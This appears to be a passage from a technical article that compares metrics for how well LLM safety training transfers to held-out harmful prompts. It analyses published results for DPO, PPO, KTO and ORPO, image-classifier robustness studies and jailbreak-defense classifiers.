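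Under a second criterion, which penalizes extra parameters heavily, equal values scored better on seven of the eight benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute this to the penalty, because unequal values add hundreds of parameters and they had only about 170 models to fit them to. They also found that one latent scale explained 47% of the variation in models' safety scores, compared with 77% for three scales. Training might therefore move a model far on one scale and hardly at all on another.

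These results compare different models rather than one model before and after training. In a test closer to a before-and-after comparison, the researchers instructed models to be as cautious as possible and gave them 196 harmful requests from HarmBench. The models' estimated positions rose by a median of 1.69. A check for unusual response patterns, set to flag 10% of normal models, flagged about 20% of these runs with two versions of the instruction and 70% with a third. With the first two versions, most of the cautious models responded much like models that are stricter by default, which is consistent with a shift along a latent scale. However, each version had only about ten runs, and the models were instructed rather than trained to be cautious.

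In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) varied the baseline directly. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would make certain statements, some typical of a psychopathic or narcissistic personality. Before each question, they showed it up to 128 examples of answers that matched the personality, which made the model more likely to answer the same way. They also used activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs.

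Bigelow and colleagues tested a formula in which steering changes the log-odds by the same amount regardless of the number of examples. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with results left out of the fitting. This is the clearest sign that an intervention can have a constant effect on the log-odds across different baselines. But they did not compare the formula with one based on a constant ratio. The pattern also did not hold when the steering was very strong, and steering had no clear effect on some models. Unlike training, steering leaves the model's weights unchanged.

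*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing (2026)* reports how many unsafe responses Llama-3.2-1B gave to 313 harmful prompts in each of several languages, before and after safety training with a method called MPO. The percentages and changes below are calculated from those counts.

| Language | Before | After | Points removed | Share of failures removed | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
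| Vietnamese | 9.9% | 2.9% | 7.0 | 71% | 1.31 |
| Chinese | 19.5% | 7.0% | 12.5 | 64% | 1.16 |
| Thai | 22.0% | 7.3% | 14.7 | 67% | 1.27 |
| Indonesian | 33.2% | 22.4% | 10.9 | 33% | 0.55 |
| Hebrew | 34.8% | 43.1% | −8.3 | −24% | −0.35 |
| Japanese | 47.6% | 24.9% | 22.7 | 48% | 1.01 |
| Bengali | 57.2% | 48.6% | 8.6 | 15% | 0.35 |

None of the three measures is constant across the languages. In Vietnamese, Chinese, Thai and Japanese, the fall in log-odds is fairly steady, between 1.01 and 1.31, while the number of points removed more than triples. But these four languages were picked out because their falls in log-odds are similar, so the measure was bound to look constant. Its steadiness is therefore not evidence that training shifted a threshold in these languages and transferred poorly to the other three. English is missing from the table because its failures fell from 6 to 0, which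 makes the fall in log-odds infinite.

#### Held-out sets with similar baselines

The choice of assumption matters less when the two baselines are close. If they are equal, all three assumptions predict equal final failure rates on both sets. The baselines were close in Zhang and colleagues' results for Gemma4-12B-it, where failures fell from 8.4% to 1.8% in the trained languages and from 9.4% to 5.6% in the held-out ones. The predicted final rate for the held-out languages is 2.8% assuming a fixed number of points, and about 2.0% assuming either a fixed blocking probability or a threshold shift. The observed 5.6% is higher than either figure, so transfer was incomplete under all three assumptions.

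## Is the model safer under shift than its in-distribution score predicts?

A model that fails on 2% of ID prompts and 20% of held-out prompts may have transferred its safety well or badly. One way to judge is to check how often other models with a 2% ID failure rate fail on the same held-out prompts. A single untrained baseline is not enough for this comparison. Image classification researchers developed a method that uses many models.

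### One reference model

Their earlier measures relied on one reference model. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created a test called ImageNet-C by damaging ImageNet photographs in 15 ways, such as noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. Some kinds of damage make objects much harder to recognize than others, so they divided each classifier's error rate by that of AlexNet, an older network:

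corruption error = error on damaged images / AlexNet's error on damaged images

Corruption error, averaged over the 15 kinds of corruption, is 100% for AlexNet, and lower is better. If AlexNet were the untrained baseline, corruption error would equal 100% minus the percentage of headroom closed.

A classifier can have a low corruption error just because it is better at recognizing objects in general. The relative version therefore subtracts the error on clean images first:

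relative corruption error = (error on damaged images − error on clean images) / (the same difference for AlexNet)

This is the classifier's raw gap divided by AlexNet's.

| Network | Error on clean images | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5% | 123.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

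All three newer networks improved on AlexNet by the first measure, but VGG-11 and ResNet-50 were less robust than AlexNet by the second. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the progress from AlexNet to ResNet came mostly from better accuracy and that robustness itself had barely changed. Some other designs, including ResNeXt, improved on both measures.

The results for JPEG compression show why the relative version can mislead. VGG-11 and AlexNet both misclassify about 61% of the compressed images, so VGG-11's corruption error is 100%. Its relative corruption error is 174%, because compression raises its error rate by about 30 points and AlexNet's by only 17. VGG-11 therefore appears far less robust, even though it is as good as AlexNet on compressed images and much better on clean ones. A more accurate classifier has more accuracy to lose, and a single reference model is not enough to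 show how much a typical classifier of that accuracy would lose.

### A trend across many models

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 conditions. For each shift, they plotted the classifiers' accuracy on the ordinary test against their accuracy under the shift. They fitted a straight line to the "standard" models, which were trained only on the ImageNet training set, without any technique meant to improve robustness. Both axes used the log-odds scale, which gave the best linear fits.

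Effective robustness is how far a model's accuracy under the shift lies above this trend:

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is the model's ID accuracy, acc₂ is its accuracy under the shift, and β(acc₁) is the accuracy the trend predicts under the shift for a standard model with the same ID accuracy. A model on the trend has a ρ of zero.

Taori and colleagues illustrate the idea with two invented models. Model A's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift, and model B's falls from 90% to 76%. B is slightly more accurate under the shift, but they would call A more robust because it loses 5 points rather than 14. Calculating ρ also requires a trend, so suppose that for standard models, the shift halves the odds of a correct answer.

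| | Odds of a correct answer, ID | Predicted odds under shift | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | ρ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 2 | 66.7% | 75% | +8.3 |
| Model B | 9 | 4.5 | 81.8% | 76% | −5.8 |

A has the higher ρ whenever the trend rises by more than one point between 80% and 90% ID accuracy. B is still the better choice for someone who only needs the best accuracy under this shift.

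On the new ImageNet test set that Recht and colleagues built, standard models' ID accuracy predicted their new accuracy almost perfectly. The drop of more than ten points on that test set was therefore normal for a classifier, not a sign of special weakness in a model. Most techniques for improving robustness gave little or no effective robustness on shifts that used real, unaltered images. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but this did not always help. One network trained on 11,000 categories of images had a ρ of +2.1 points on the new test set, while another trained on 300 million images had a ρ of −0.2.

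### The trend in failure rates

For safety, ρ is the predicted failure rate under the shift minus the actual rate, so a positive value still means the model does better than predicted. In the running example, the trend line would come from testing many other models on the same ID and held-out prompts. Suppose the untrained baseline lies exactly on this line. The prediction for the trained model then depends on its slope.

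| Slope on the log-odds scale | Predicted rate, harder set | ρ, harder set | Predicted rate, easier set | ρ, easier set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% | −9.1 points | 0.4% | −0.6 points |
| 0.7 | 20.6% | +0.6 points | 0.9% | −0.1 points |

A slope of 1 gives the same predictions as the threshold model. The trained model then fails about 9 points more often on the harder set than its in-distribution score predicts. With a slope of 0.7, its 20% failure rate is almost exactly what the trend predicts.

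The method's main attraction for safety research is that evaluators with many models can measure the slope, which they would have to assume if they had only one baseline. However, the trend shows what is normal for the models used to fit it, which may not be full transfer. If ordinary safety training transfers poorly, a new method that transfers equally poorly will have a ρ of zero.

### Better than predicted, worse than before

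A model can have positive effective robustness even if the technique under study made it worse. Taori and colleagues therefore also define relative robustness:

τ = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Here f is the original model and f′ is the model with the robustness technique. When measured in failure rates, τ is the safety gain on the held-out shift, which is 40 points on the harder set in the running example. Taori and colleagues argue that a useful technique should have both positive ρ and positive τ.

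The two measures had opposite signs for adversarial training, which uses images with tiny changes designed to fool the classifier. One test scored each classifier on the worst of several neighboring video frames. On that test, adversarially trained models had an average ρ of +6.7 points. Taori and colleagues could compare the versions built on ResNet-50 with the original network, and those versions averaged +4.3 points for ρ and −8.5 points for τ. They were more accurate on the video test than standard models with the same ID accuracy, but less accurate than the original ResNet-50.

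Both results make sense once τ is split into two parts:

τ = [β(acc₁(f′)) − β(acc₁(f))] + [ρ(f′) − ρ(f)]

The first bracket is the trend's predicted change in accuracy under the shift, given the change in ID accuracy. The second is the change in effective robustness, ρ. If the original ResNet-50 lay on the trend, adversarial training lowered its predicted accuracy under the shift by 12.8 points, and the increase in ρ offset only 4.3 of them.

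The same formula, with a slope of 1, predicts a safety gain of 49.1 points on the harder set, so the actual gain of 40 points falls 9.1 short. Training made the model much safer under the shift (τ is positive), but by less than its ID improvement predicted (ρ is negative). Both signs are the reverse of those in the adversarial training result.

### Which test set counts as in-distribution

Effective robustness assumes that one ID test suits every model. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that the conclusion can reverse when one test doesn't suit them all. They compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs from the internet. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the ID test, but the ImageNet models mostly appeared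 more robust when the test set was drawn from YFCC.

A model tends to score lower on an in-distribution test that does not match its training data. The trend then predicts a lower score under the shift too. The model can beat this lower prediction more easily, so the mismatch looks like robustness.

Shi and colleagues' remedy is to use one ID test for each source of training data and predict performance under the shift from both scores:

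L(predicted accuracy) = w₁ L(accuracy on ID test 1) + w₂ L(accuracy on ID test 2) + c

L is the log-odds, and a regression across many models sets w₁, w₂ and c, so the trend is a plane instead of a line. The fit improved most in a comparison of ImageNet models with models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images. On a test of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, the share of variation that the trend explained rose from 22% to 98%. Averaged over four shifted tests, the LAION models' effective robustness fell from +6.0 points to zero.

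The right ID test may depend on the purpose. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) studied CLIP models, which learn from captioned images. They acknowledge that none of the models stands out when YFCC is also used as a source, but they kept ImageNet as the only ID test because they were studying shifts away from ImageNet. By that standard, most of the CLIP models were clearly more robust than classifiers trained on ImageNet, and the ratio of shifted to ID accuracy led to similar conclusions. CLIP models lose less accuracy than others between ImageNet and its variants, but Shi and colleagues' results suggest that this reflects the choice of ID test rather than a general advantage.

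The same problem would affect comparisons between models from different AI companies, which train on different and mostly private safety data. Suppose an evaluator uses one public collection of harmful requests as the ID test for every model. A model whose safety training data was less similar to that collection would probably fail on it more often. The trend would then predict more failures under the shift, so the model could appear robust merely because its ID score was poor.

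Shi and colleagues' remedy requires knowing what data every model was trained on, so outside evaluators could rarely use it. A company comparing several training methods on the same safety data would not have this problem.

### What a safety trend would need

The first requirement is a large group of models trained without the intervention under study. Taori and colleagues had 78 standard models, but there is no obvious equivalent among released chatbots, since nearly all have had some safety training and companies rarely disclose how much. A developer could create such a group by training many copies of one starting model on different amounts of ordinary safety data. Shi and colleagues did something similar with subsets of their image collections.

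The group's ID failure rates must also cover a range that includes the rate of the model being evaluated. If the group's models all failed on 10% to 40% of ID prompts, the evaluator would have to extend the line well beyond the data to predict the result for a model that fails on 2%. A small error in the slope could then change the verdict, as it does in the running example.

#### Enough failures to measure

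Many models rarely fail on simple ID tests. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), four of eight models gave safe responses to at least 99% of plain AdvBench requests, and one of the four had no failures. On a test with 500 prompts, going from one failure to two changes the log-odds about as much as raising the failure rate from 20% to 33%. Chance alone could therefore move a very safe model a long way along the horizontal axis.

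A model with no ID failures has infinite log-odds, so it cannot be used to fit the line. If it is the model under study, any rising line predicts that it will never fail under the shift, so any failure there makes it less safe than predicted. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports two such models, both safety-tuned versions of one reasoning model. They were safe every time in the direct version of a test, but not when they had to piece together the harmful goal from fragments. Safety tuning had also raised their refusal rates on harmless prompts from 1.6% to 41.2% and 36.4%, an increase that ρ does not measure.

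A larger in-distribution test would produce more failures to count. Harder prompts would too, but only if they come from the same source as the training data.

#### A straight and stable line

The way researchers collect test examples can make the relationship between in-distribution (ID) accuracy and accuracy under shift nonlinear. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models with lower ID accuracy than ResNet-50 did little better than chance on these photographs. Above that level, each extra point of ID accuracy came with a gain of at least 8 points on ImageNet-A, so they had to fit separate lines for models below and above ResNet-50's ID accuracy.

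Safety researchers could create the same pattern by collecting prompts that broke one particular model. If they fit a single straight line to the results, some models would have a positive ρ and others a negative one only because the real trend is curved.

Testing only a few models can also produce a spurious trend. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared models on several safety tests for AI agents. One measured how often a model recognized harmless records of agent behavior as harmless, and another how far it avoided carrying out harmful tasks. The two scores had a rank correlation of −0.64 across the first seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but +0.02 across 18 models.

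When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Even when they left out only one company's models, the correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39, depending on the company. The two tests measure different behaviors, so there was little reason to expect a stable relationship, but these results show the risk of fitting a safety trend to a handful of models.

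Another pair of tests in the study is closer to an in-distribution test and a shifted one, because both measure compliance with harmful requests, one on the harmful agent tasks and the other on chat prompts with jailbreaks. The rank correlation between the two across 19 models, adjusted for general knowledge, was +0.72. This suggests a safety trend is possible, but the uncertainty interval ran from +0.17 to +0.97, so its strength is very unclear.

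### The closest uses in safety research

No published study appears to have calculated effective robustness for refusal or jailbreak rates. The closest work predicts a model's safety from its general capability rather than its in-distribution safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) correlated models' scores on safety benchmarks with a general capability score to find out which benchmarks mostly measure capability. Effective robustness instead measures how far an individual model departs from the trend.

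Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, come closer to this. They used language models to attack 29 target models with four jailbreak methods, in more than 600 attacker-target pairings. For each target, they fitted a straight line relating the log-odds of a successful attack to the capability gap between attacker and target, measured by the MMLU-Pro benchmark. They took the log-odds scale from later research on the image-classifier trends.

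An attacker exactly as capable as its target succeeds on about 31% of harmful requests, according to the median trend. If such an attacker succeeded on only 10% against some target, that target would be 21 percentage points safer than its capability predicts. This is the same calculation as ρ, with capability in place of the ID score. ID failure rates would have predicted poorly here because the targets rarely complied with harmful requests that came without a jailbreak.

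Four early Llama models were much harder to jailbreak than their capability predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that intensive safety training explains this. Llama3-8B seems to have had adversarial training. The Llama 2 models were known to refuse too much, so some of their apparent robustness may come from refusing harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

The researchers left these four models out of the median trend because they fitted it poorly. Taori and colleagues instead chose their standard models by how the developers had trained them, regardless of where they fell on the plot. Removing models because they are far from the line makes the trend look tighter and the removed models look more unusual. Researchers building a safety version of this measure should likewise choose the standard models before anyone sees their results under the shift.

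## Do the metrics disagree on published safety results?

The metrics disagree on the results published by Janiak and colleagues, as well as on invented numbers. Their data can be used to compare the metrics because they tested one untrained baseline and four training methods on the same ID and held-out prompts. The metrics disagree about which method transfers best, and they give very different impressions of the method that the researchers ranked last.

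### Four training methods

The baseline is LLaMA-7B after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate responses to ordinary instructions, with no safety data. The researchers then trained this model further in four ways, each time on a mix of ordinary and safety examples:

- DPO learns from pairs of better and worse responses.
- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes its own responses, and a separate reward model scores them.
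- Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) does not need pairs. It learns from single responses labeled good or bad.
- Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) trains the model to imitate the better response and to favor it over the worse one at the same time.

The ID test has 2,465 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, which also supplied the safety training data. The held-out tests have 700 prompts from BeaverTails and 1,000 from DataAdvisor. A failure is a false acceptance, meaning the model gives a harmful answer to a harmful prompt. These are the published rates at temperature 1.0, which makes the model's word choice fairly random.

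| | ID | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained baseline | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |

A larger Llama model judged whether each response was worse than a reference response. The references for the ID prompts came from the data set. For the held-out prompts, the same larger model wrote the references and the researchers corrected them by hand. A response might therefore pass more easily on one set than on another. This weakens comparisons between columns, including the raw gap, more than comparisons within a column, where all models are judged against the same references.

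The published rates for BeaverTails give the following scores. The headroom ratio is the headroom closed on the held-out set divided by the headroom closed on the ID set.

| BeaverTails | Raw gap (points) | R | Headroom ratio | Log-odds transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 9.5 | 262% | 88% | 87% |
| PPO | 12.7 | 281% | 94% | 125% |
| KTO | 24.6 | 190% | 64% | 71% |
| ORPO | 33.1 | 150% | 50% | 69% |

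R is above 100% for every method because the baseline fails three times as often on BeaverTails as on the ID prompts. Even ORPO appears to have kept one and a half times its safety gain, although it still fails on 41.6% of BeaverTails prompts. By the headroom ratio, ORPO was about half as effective on BeaverTails, where it removed 28% of the baseline's failures, compared with 56% on the ID prompts.

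### Why PPO overtakes DPO

DPO has the smallest raw gap, but PPO scores best on the other three metrics. Yet the PPO model failed more often on both sets, at 5.2% and 17.9% compared with 1.5% and 11.0% for DPO.

DPO closed 92% of the headroom on the ID prompts and 81% on BeaverTails, while PPO closed 73% and 69%. PPO's headroom ratio is higher because its ID result is lower. If PPO had matched DPO on the ID prompts with the same BeaverTails result, its ratio would have been 75% instead of 94%. R also favors PPO because PPO's ID gain was smaller, at 14.3 points compared with DPO's 18.0.

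These metrics in effect set a target for each method based on its in-distribution result. For BeaverTails, the targets depend on whether full transfer means a fixed blocking probability or a threshold shift.

| Failure rate on BeaverTails | Target, fixed blocking probability | Target, threshold shift | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.5% | 8.0% | 11.0% |
| PPO | 15.5% | 23.9% | 17.9% |
| KTO | 11.9% | 19.3% | 28.6% |
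| ORPO | 25.3% | 34.7% | 41.6% |

DPO has the lowest failure rate but misses both of its targets, because its excellent ID result makes them hard to reach. PPO misses one target and beats the other, so its headroom ratio is below 100% while its log-odds transfer is 125%. The 125% doesn't show that PPO gained something extra under the shift, because the figure depends on the threshold model and PPO still fails more than three times as often on BeaverTails as on the ID prompts.

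#### How firm is PPO's lead?

PPO's lead in the headroom ratio could be due to chance. If the prompts are independent, the difference between 88% and 94% has a margin of error of about 10 points. The difference in R is also well within its margin of error. Only the lead in log-odds transfer, 125% compared with 87%, is hard to explain by random variation between prompts.

Janiak and colleagues also tested the models at temperature 0.1, which makes the responses much less random. PPO still did better than DPO on all three metrics, with a headroom ratio of 106% for PPO and 88% for DPO. This is only weak confirmation, because the models and prompts were the same.

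A few wrong verdicts from the judge could matter more. In the March 2026 version of the paper, Janiak and colleagues compared the judge with other models. For DPO responses at temperature 0.1, the judge agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 98.5% of safety verdicts. The 1.5% disagreement is as large as DPO's entire ID failure rate at temperature 1.0.

Suppose the judge had missed half of DPO's ID failures, so that the true rate was 3.0%, and that all the other rates were correct. DPO's scores on BeaverTails would change as follows:

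| DPO on BeaverTails | ID failure rate of 1.5% | ID failure rate of 3.0% |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | 9.5 points | 8.0 points |
| R | 262% | 285% |
| Headroom ratio | 88% | 96% |
| Log-odds transfer | 87% | 117% |

The model would be less safe than the researchers thought, yet every transfer score would improve. Log-odds transfer would change the most, from below full transfer to above it. Human annotators agreed with the judge on 98.4% of false-acceptance verdicts, but they rated responses from four other models, so their agreement does not rule out such an error for DPO.

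### ORPO on DataAdvisor

The metrics diverge further on DataAdvisor, where the untrained baseline fails on 91.3% of prompts.

| DataAdvisor | Raw gap (points) | R | Headroom ratio | Log-odds transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.9 | 494% | 105% | 219% |
| PPO | −3.2 | 624% | 133% | 420% |
| KTO | 30.3 | 368% | 79% | 170% |
| ORPO | 37.3 | 414% | 88% | 263% |

ORPO's results could support the claim that its safety collapses under the shift, that it keeps most of its effect, or that it transfers several times over. Each metric leads to a different claim for a specific reason:

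- The raw gap is 37.3 points because ORPO fails on 45.8% of DataAdvisor prompts and only 8.5% of ID prompts. It takes no account of the baseline's much larger gap of 71.8 points.
- R is 414% because training removed 45.5 points of failure on DataAdvisor and 11.0 on the ID prompts. The baseline fails 4.7 times as often on DataAdvisor, so there were far more failures to remove.
- The headroom ratio is 88% because ORPO removed about half of the baseline's failures on DataAdvisor and 56% on the ID prompts.
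- Log-odds transfer is 263% because the odds of failure fell from 10.5 to 0.85 on DataAdvisor, a factor of 12. On the ID prompts they fell by a factor of only 2.6.

The 88% best describes ORPO's effect here. ORPO was only moderately effective on the ID prompts and nearly as effective on DataAdvisor. That is fairly good transfer of a weak improvement, and the resulting model is still unsafe. The 263% has less support because it assumes that a threshold shift describes prompts on which the baseline almost always fails. Under that assumption, ORPO's target on DataAdvisor is a failure rate of 80%, which is very easy to beat.

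KTO also shows this effect. It has a lower failure rate than ORPO on every set and a smaller raw gap on DataAdvisor, but ORPO scores higher on the other three metrics. KTO closed 79% of the headroom on the ID prompts and 62% on DataAdvisor. It was more effective than ORPO on both sets but lost a larger share of its effect on DataAdvisor.

This reversal is less certain than the one between DPO and PPO. ORPO's headroom ratio was 88% and KTO's was 79%, a difference of 9 points with a margin of error of about 13 points. At temperature 0.1, the ratios were 79% for ORPO and 80% for KTO, and KTO was also slightly ahead on R. ORPO did better on log-odds transfer at both temperatures.

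### The published gaps and the verdict on ORPO

Janiak and colleagues report the raw gap in a composite safety score and use none of the baseline-adjusted metrics. The score combines three error rates: false acceptance, a broader measure of harmfulness, and over-refusal on separate sets of ordinary prompts.

| | BeaverTails, published composite gap | BeaverTails, false-acceptance gap | DataAdvisor, published composite gap | DataAdvisor, false-acceptance gap |
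|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained baseline | 25.7 | 38.6 | 47.2 | 71.8 |
| DPO | 6.9 | 9.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| PPO | 9.7 | 12.7 | −2.5 | −3.2 |
| KTO | 17.7 | 24.6 | 20.7 | 30.3 |
| ORPO | 22.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 | 37.3 |

The composite gaps are about a third smaller than the gaps in false acceptance and harmfulness because the composite also averages in over-refusal, which hardly changes between the sets. For ORPO on BeaverTails, false acceptance and harmfulness each rise by 33.1 points and over-refusal rises by 0.3, which averages to 22.2. A reader who took 22.2 points as the rise in harmful answers would underestimate it.

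(There are two apparent errors in the published composites. One table gives DPO's ID score as 0.966, but the gap of 6.9 points requires 0.986. KTO's ID score is 0.980, while its three error rates imply 0.968, which would lower its gap on BeaverTails from 17.7 to about 16.5 points. Neither changes the order of the methods.)

The four methods rank in the same order by composite gap and by false-acceptance gap, with ORPO last on both held-out sets. Janiak and colleagues conclude that ORPO generalizes worst and suggest that the imitation part of its training may be responsible.

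On BeaverTails, the other metrics mostly support the verdict. ORPO has the lowest R and the lowest headroom ratio, and it is roughly tied with KTO on log-odds transfer. On DataAdvisor, the verdict depends on using the raw gap. A simpler description of those results is that ORPO was the least effective method everywhere, including on the ID prompts.

The untrained baseline has a larger gap than the ORPO model on both sets, so ORPO training narrowed the gap, by 5.5 points on BeaverTails and 34.5 points on DataAdvisor. The other three methods narrowed it more.

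#### A second model

The March 2026 version repeats the experiment on Qwen2, a newer model, with every method except PPO. ORPO again has the highest failure rate of the trained models on all three sets. But KTO now has the lowest, at 1.7% on the ID prompts, 16.9% on BeaverTails and 15.8% on DataAdvisor. DPO's rates are 7.3%, 42.4% and 42.1%, so its success with LLaMA-7B did not carry over.

On DataAdvisor, ORPO again has the largest published gap of the trained models, at 36.3 points compared with 33.6 for DPO and 13.7 for KTO. On BeaverTails, however, Janiak and colleagues give ORPO a smaller composite gap than DPO, at 24.9 points compared with 35.6. ORPO's false-acceptance gap there is slightly larger than DPO's, at 36.8 points compared with 35.1. DPO's composite gap is almost the same as its false-acceptance gap, while ORPO's is about a third smaller, as in the LLaMA results. The two figures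 may not come from the same calculation.

The baseline-adjusted metrics have a more serious problem. According to the published table, the Qwen2 baseline falsely accepts only 0.4% of harmful prompts in BeaverTails, compared with 17.4% on the ID prompts and 83.4% on DataAdvisor. The table also lists the baseline as refusing 60.3% of the harmless prompts in another set, although no trained model refuses more than 1.5% of harmless prompts in any set. The 0.4% and 60.3% were probably swapped.

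If the baseline false acceptance rate on BeaverTails is really 60.3%, the headroom ratio is 51% for DPO, 56% for ORPO and 80% for KTO. If it is 0.4%, all three methods made the model much less safe. The raw gap is the same either way because it does not use the baseline. Including a baseline makes a transfer score more informative but adds two measurements that can be wrong.

ORPO's weak results may also be specific to this setup. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compared ORPO with supervised fine-tuning on three newer models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, Gemma-2-9B failed on 31.6% of prompts after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, 7.9% after a version that added reasoning, and 0.0% after ORPO. The models trained with ORPO had low failure rates but often refused harmless requests. There was no ID test, so a transfer score can't be calculated,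 but the results make it unlikely that ORPO always performs badly on unfamiliar harmful prompts.

### Percentage reduction and fold reduction

Two descriptions of one result can disagree as strongly as two metrics. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied how quickly a developer could block new kinds of jailbreak after seeing a few examples. Their best method retrains a guardrail, a classifier that screens each prompt.

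The researchers took one successful example from each of six jailbreak strategies and used a language model to generate up to 1,000 imitations per strategy. They trained the classifier on these imitations and harmless prompts, then adjusted its threshold so the system would refuse about as often as before. The ID test applied the same strategies to new harmful goals, and the held-out test used unseen variants of the strategies. The baseline was the same system before retraining, with a classifier that already had safety training.

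The paper reports the result in two forms:

| | ID | Held-out variants | Held-out relative to ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold reduction in attack success (abstract) | More than 240 | More than 15 | About 6%, or one-sixteenth |
| Percentage reduction in attack success (introduction) | 99.6% | 93.6% | 94% |

By the percentages, the defense keeps 94% of its effect on unseen variants. By the fold reductions, it is sixteen times weaker. Both descriptions are correct, because a fold reduction F and a percentage reduction H contain the same information:

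H = 1 − 1/F

A 240-fold reduction equals 99.58%, and a 15-fold reduction equals 93.33%, which match the introduction's figures apart from rounding. The percentage is the share of attacks that the defense stops, while the fold reduction depends on how many still succeed. Out of 1,000 attacks that would have succeeded before retraining, the new classifier stops about 996 on the ID test and 936 on the held-out test. The number stopped is only about 6% lower on the held-out test, but the number that still succeed is sixteen times as high, at 64 instead of 4.

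The percentage is more useful for estimating how much harm the defense prevents when attacks are about equally harmful. The fold reduction is more useful when a single success could do great harm, or when attackers can keep trying. Suppose an attacker makes 50 attempts that would all have succeeded before retraining, and the new classifier's misses are independent. The chance of at least one success is about 18% if the classifier misses 0.4% of attempts, but 96% if it misses 6.4%. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker learns from failures and a classifier may block similar prompts for the same reason. Still, a defense that keeps 94% of its effect can offer little protection against a persistent attacker.

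A logarithmic scale gives a third result. Engineers often measure reliability in "nines", where 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. A 240-fold reduction is 2.4 nines and a 15-fold reduction is 1.2, so the defense keeps 49% of its effect on this scale.

The raw gap makes the loss look minor. Peng and colleagues report an average attack success rate of about 1.3% across the ID and held-out sets. If that average weights the two sets equally, their rates sum to about 2.6%, so the raw gap can be at most about 2.6 points. The 94% is the headroom ratio, and it would equal R only if attacks succeeded equally often on both sets before retraining.

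The fold reduction also depends on very few successful attacks. The researchers tested six strategies against three chatbots, leaving out one pairing in which the attack never worked. If they tried 100 harmful goals in each of the other 17 pairings, the ID test had 1,700 attacks. After a 240-fold reduction, at most about seven could still succeed. If five succeeded, a sixth success would lower the fold reduction from 240 to 200, but the percentage reduction only from 99.6% to 99.5%.

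*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later, more elaborate classifier defense that judges a response together with the conversation around it, and runs its more compute-intensive checks only on exchanges that a lighter check has flagged. The earlier *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) shows how a held-out set can give a misleading transfer score. Its classifiers for screening a chatbot's responses did better on the "out-of-distribution" test than on the in-distribution test.

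The researchers created the shift by changing the prompts in ways that the prompt classifier had not seen in training. They did not design a shift for the response classifiers. The altered prompts also seemed to make the chatbot's responses worse, which may have made harmful ones easier to spot. A transfer score above 100% would then reflect an easier test rather than better generalization. The classifier in *Rapid Response* screens prompts, so the altered prompts are a real shift for it.

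#### Fold reductions for the four training methods

Applied to the LLaMA-7B results on BeaverTails, fold reductions nearly turn the published verdict around.

| | Fold reduction, ID | Fold reduction, BeaverTails | BeaverTails relative to ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 13.0 | 5.3 | 41% |
| PPO | 3.8 | 3.2 | 87% |
| KTO | 4.9 | 2.0 | 42% |
| ORPO | 2.3 | 1.4 | 61% |

ORPO is now second and DPO is last, although ORPO leaves almost four times as many failures on BeaverTails. DPO's ID failure rate is so low that its ID fold reduction is very large, and its fold reduction on BeaverTails looks poor by comparison. ORPO's ID fold reduction was small and could not shrink much, because training with no effect has a fold reduction of 1. Such training would score 100% for transfer, since its fold reduction would be 1 on both sets.

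Taking the logarithm of each fold reduction before dividing avoids this problem, because the logarithm of 1 is zero and training that changes nothing has no score. The results become 89% for PPO, 65% for DPO, 45% for KTO and 40% for ORPO, which puts ORPO last again.

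## What can a single averaged score conceal?

Researchers often test a model on several held-out shifts and combine the results into one number. That number depends on how they combine them.

In the running example, training closed 67% of the headroom on the harder set and 80% on the easier one, an average of 73%. The alternative is to pool the prompts from both sets and calculate headroom closed once. If each set has 100 prompts, the untrained baseline fails on 65 of the 200 (60 + 5) and the trained model fails on 21 (20 + 1), so pooled headroom closed is (65 − 21)/65 = 68%.

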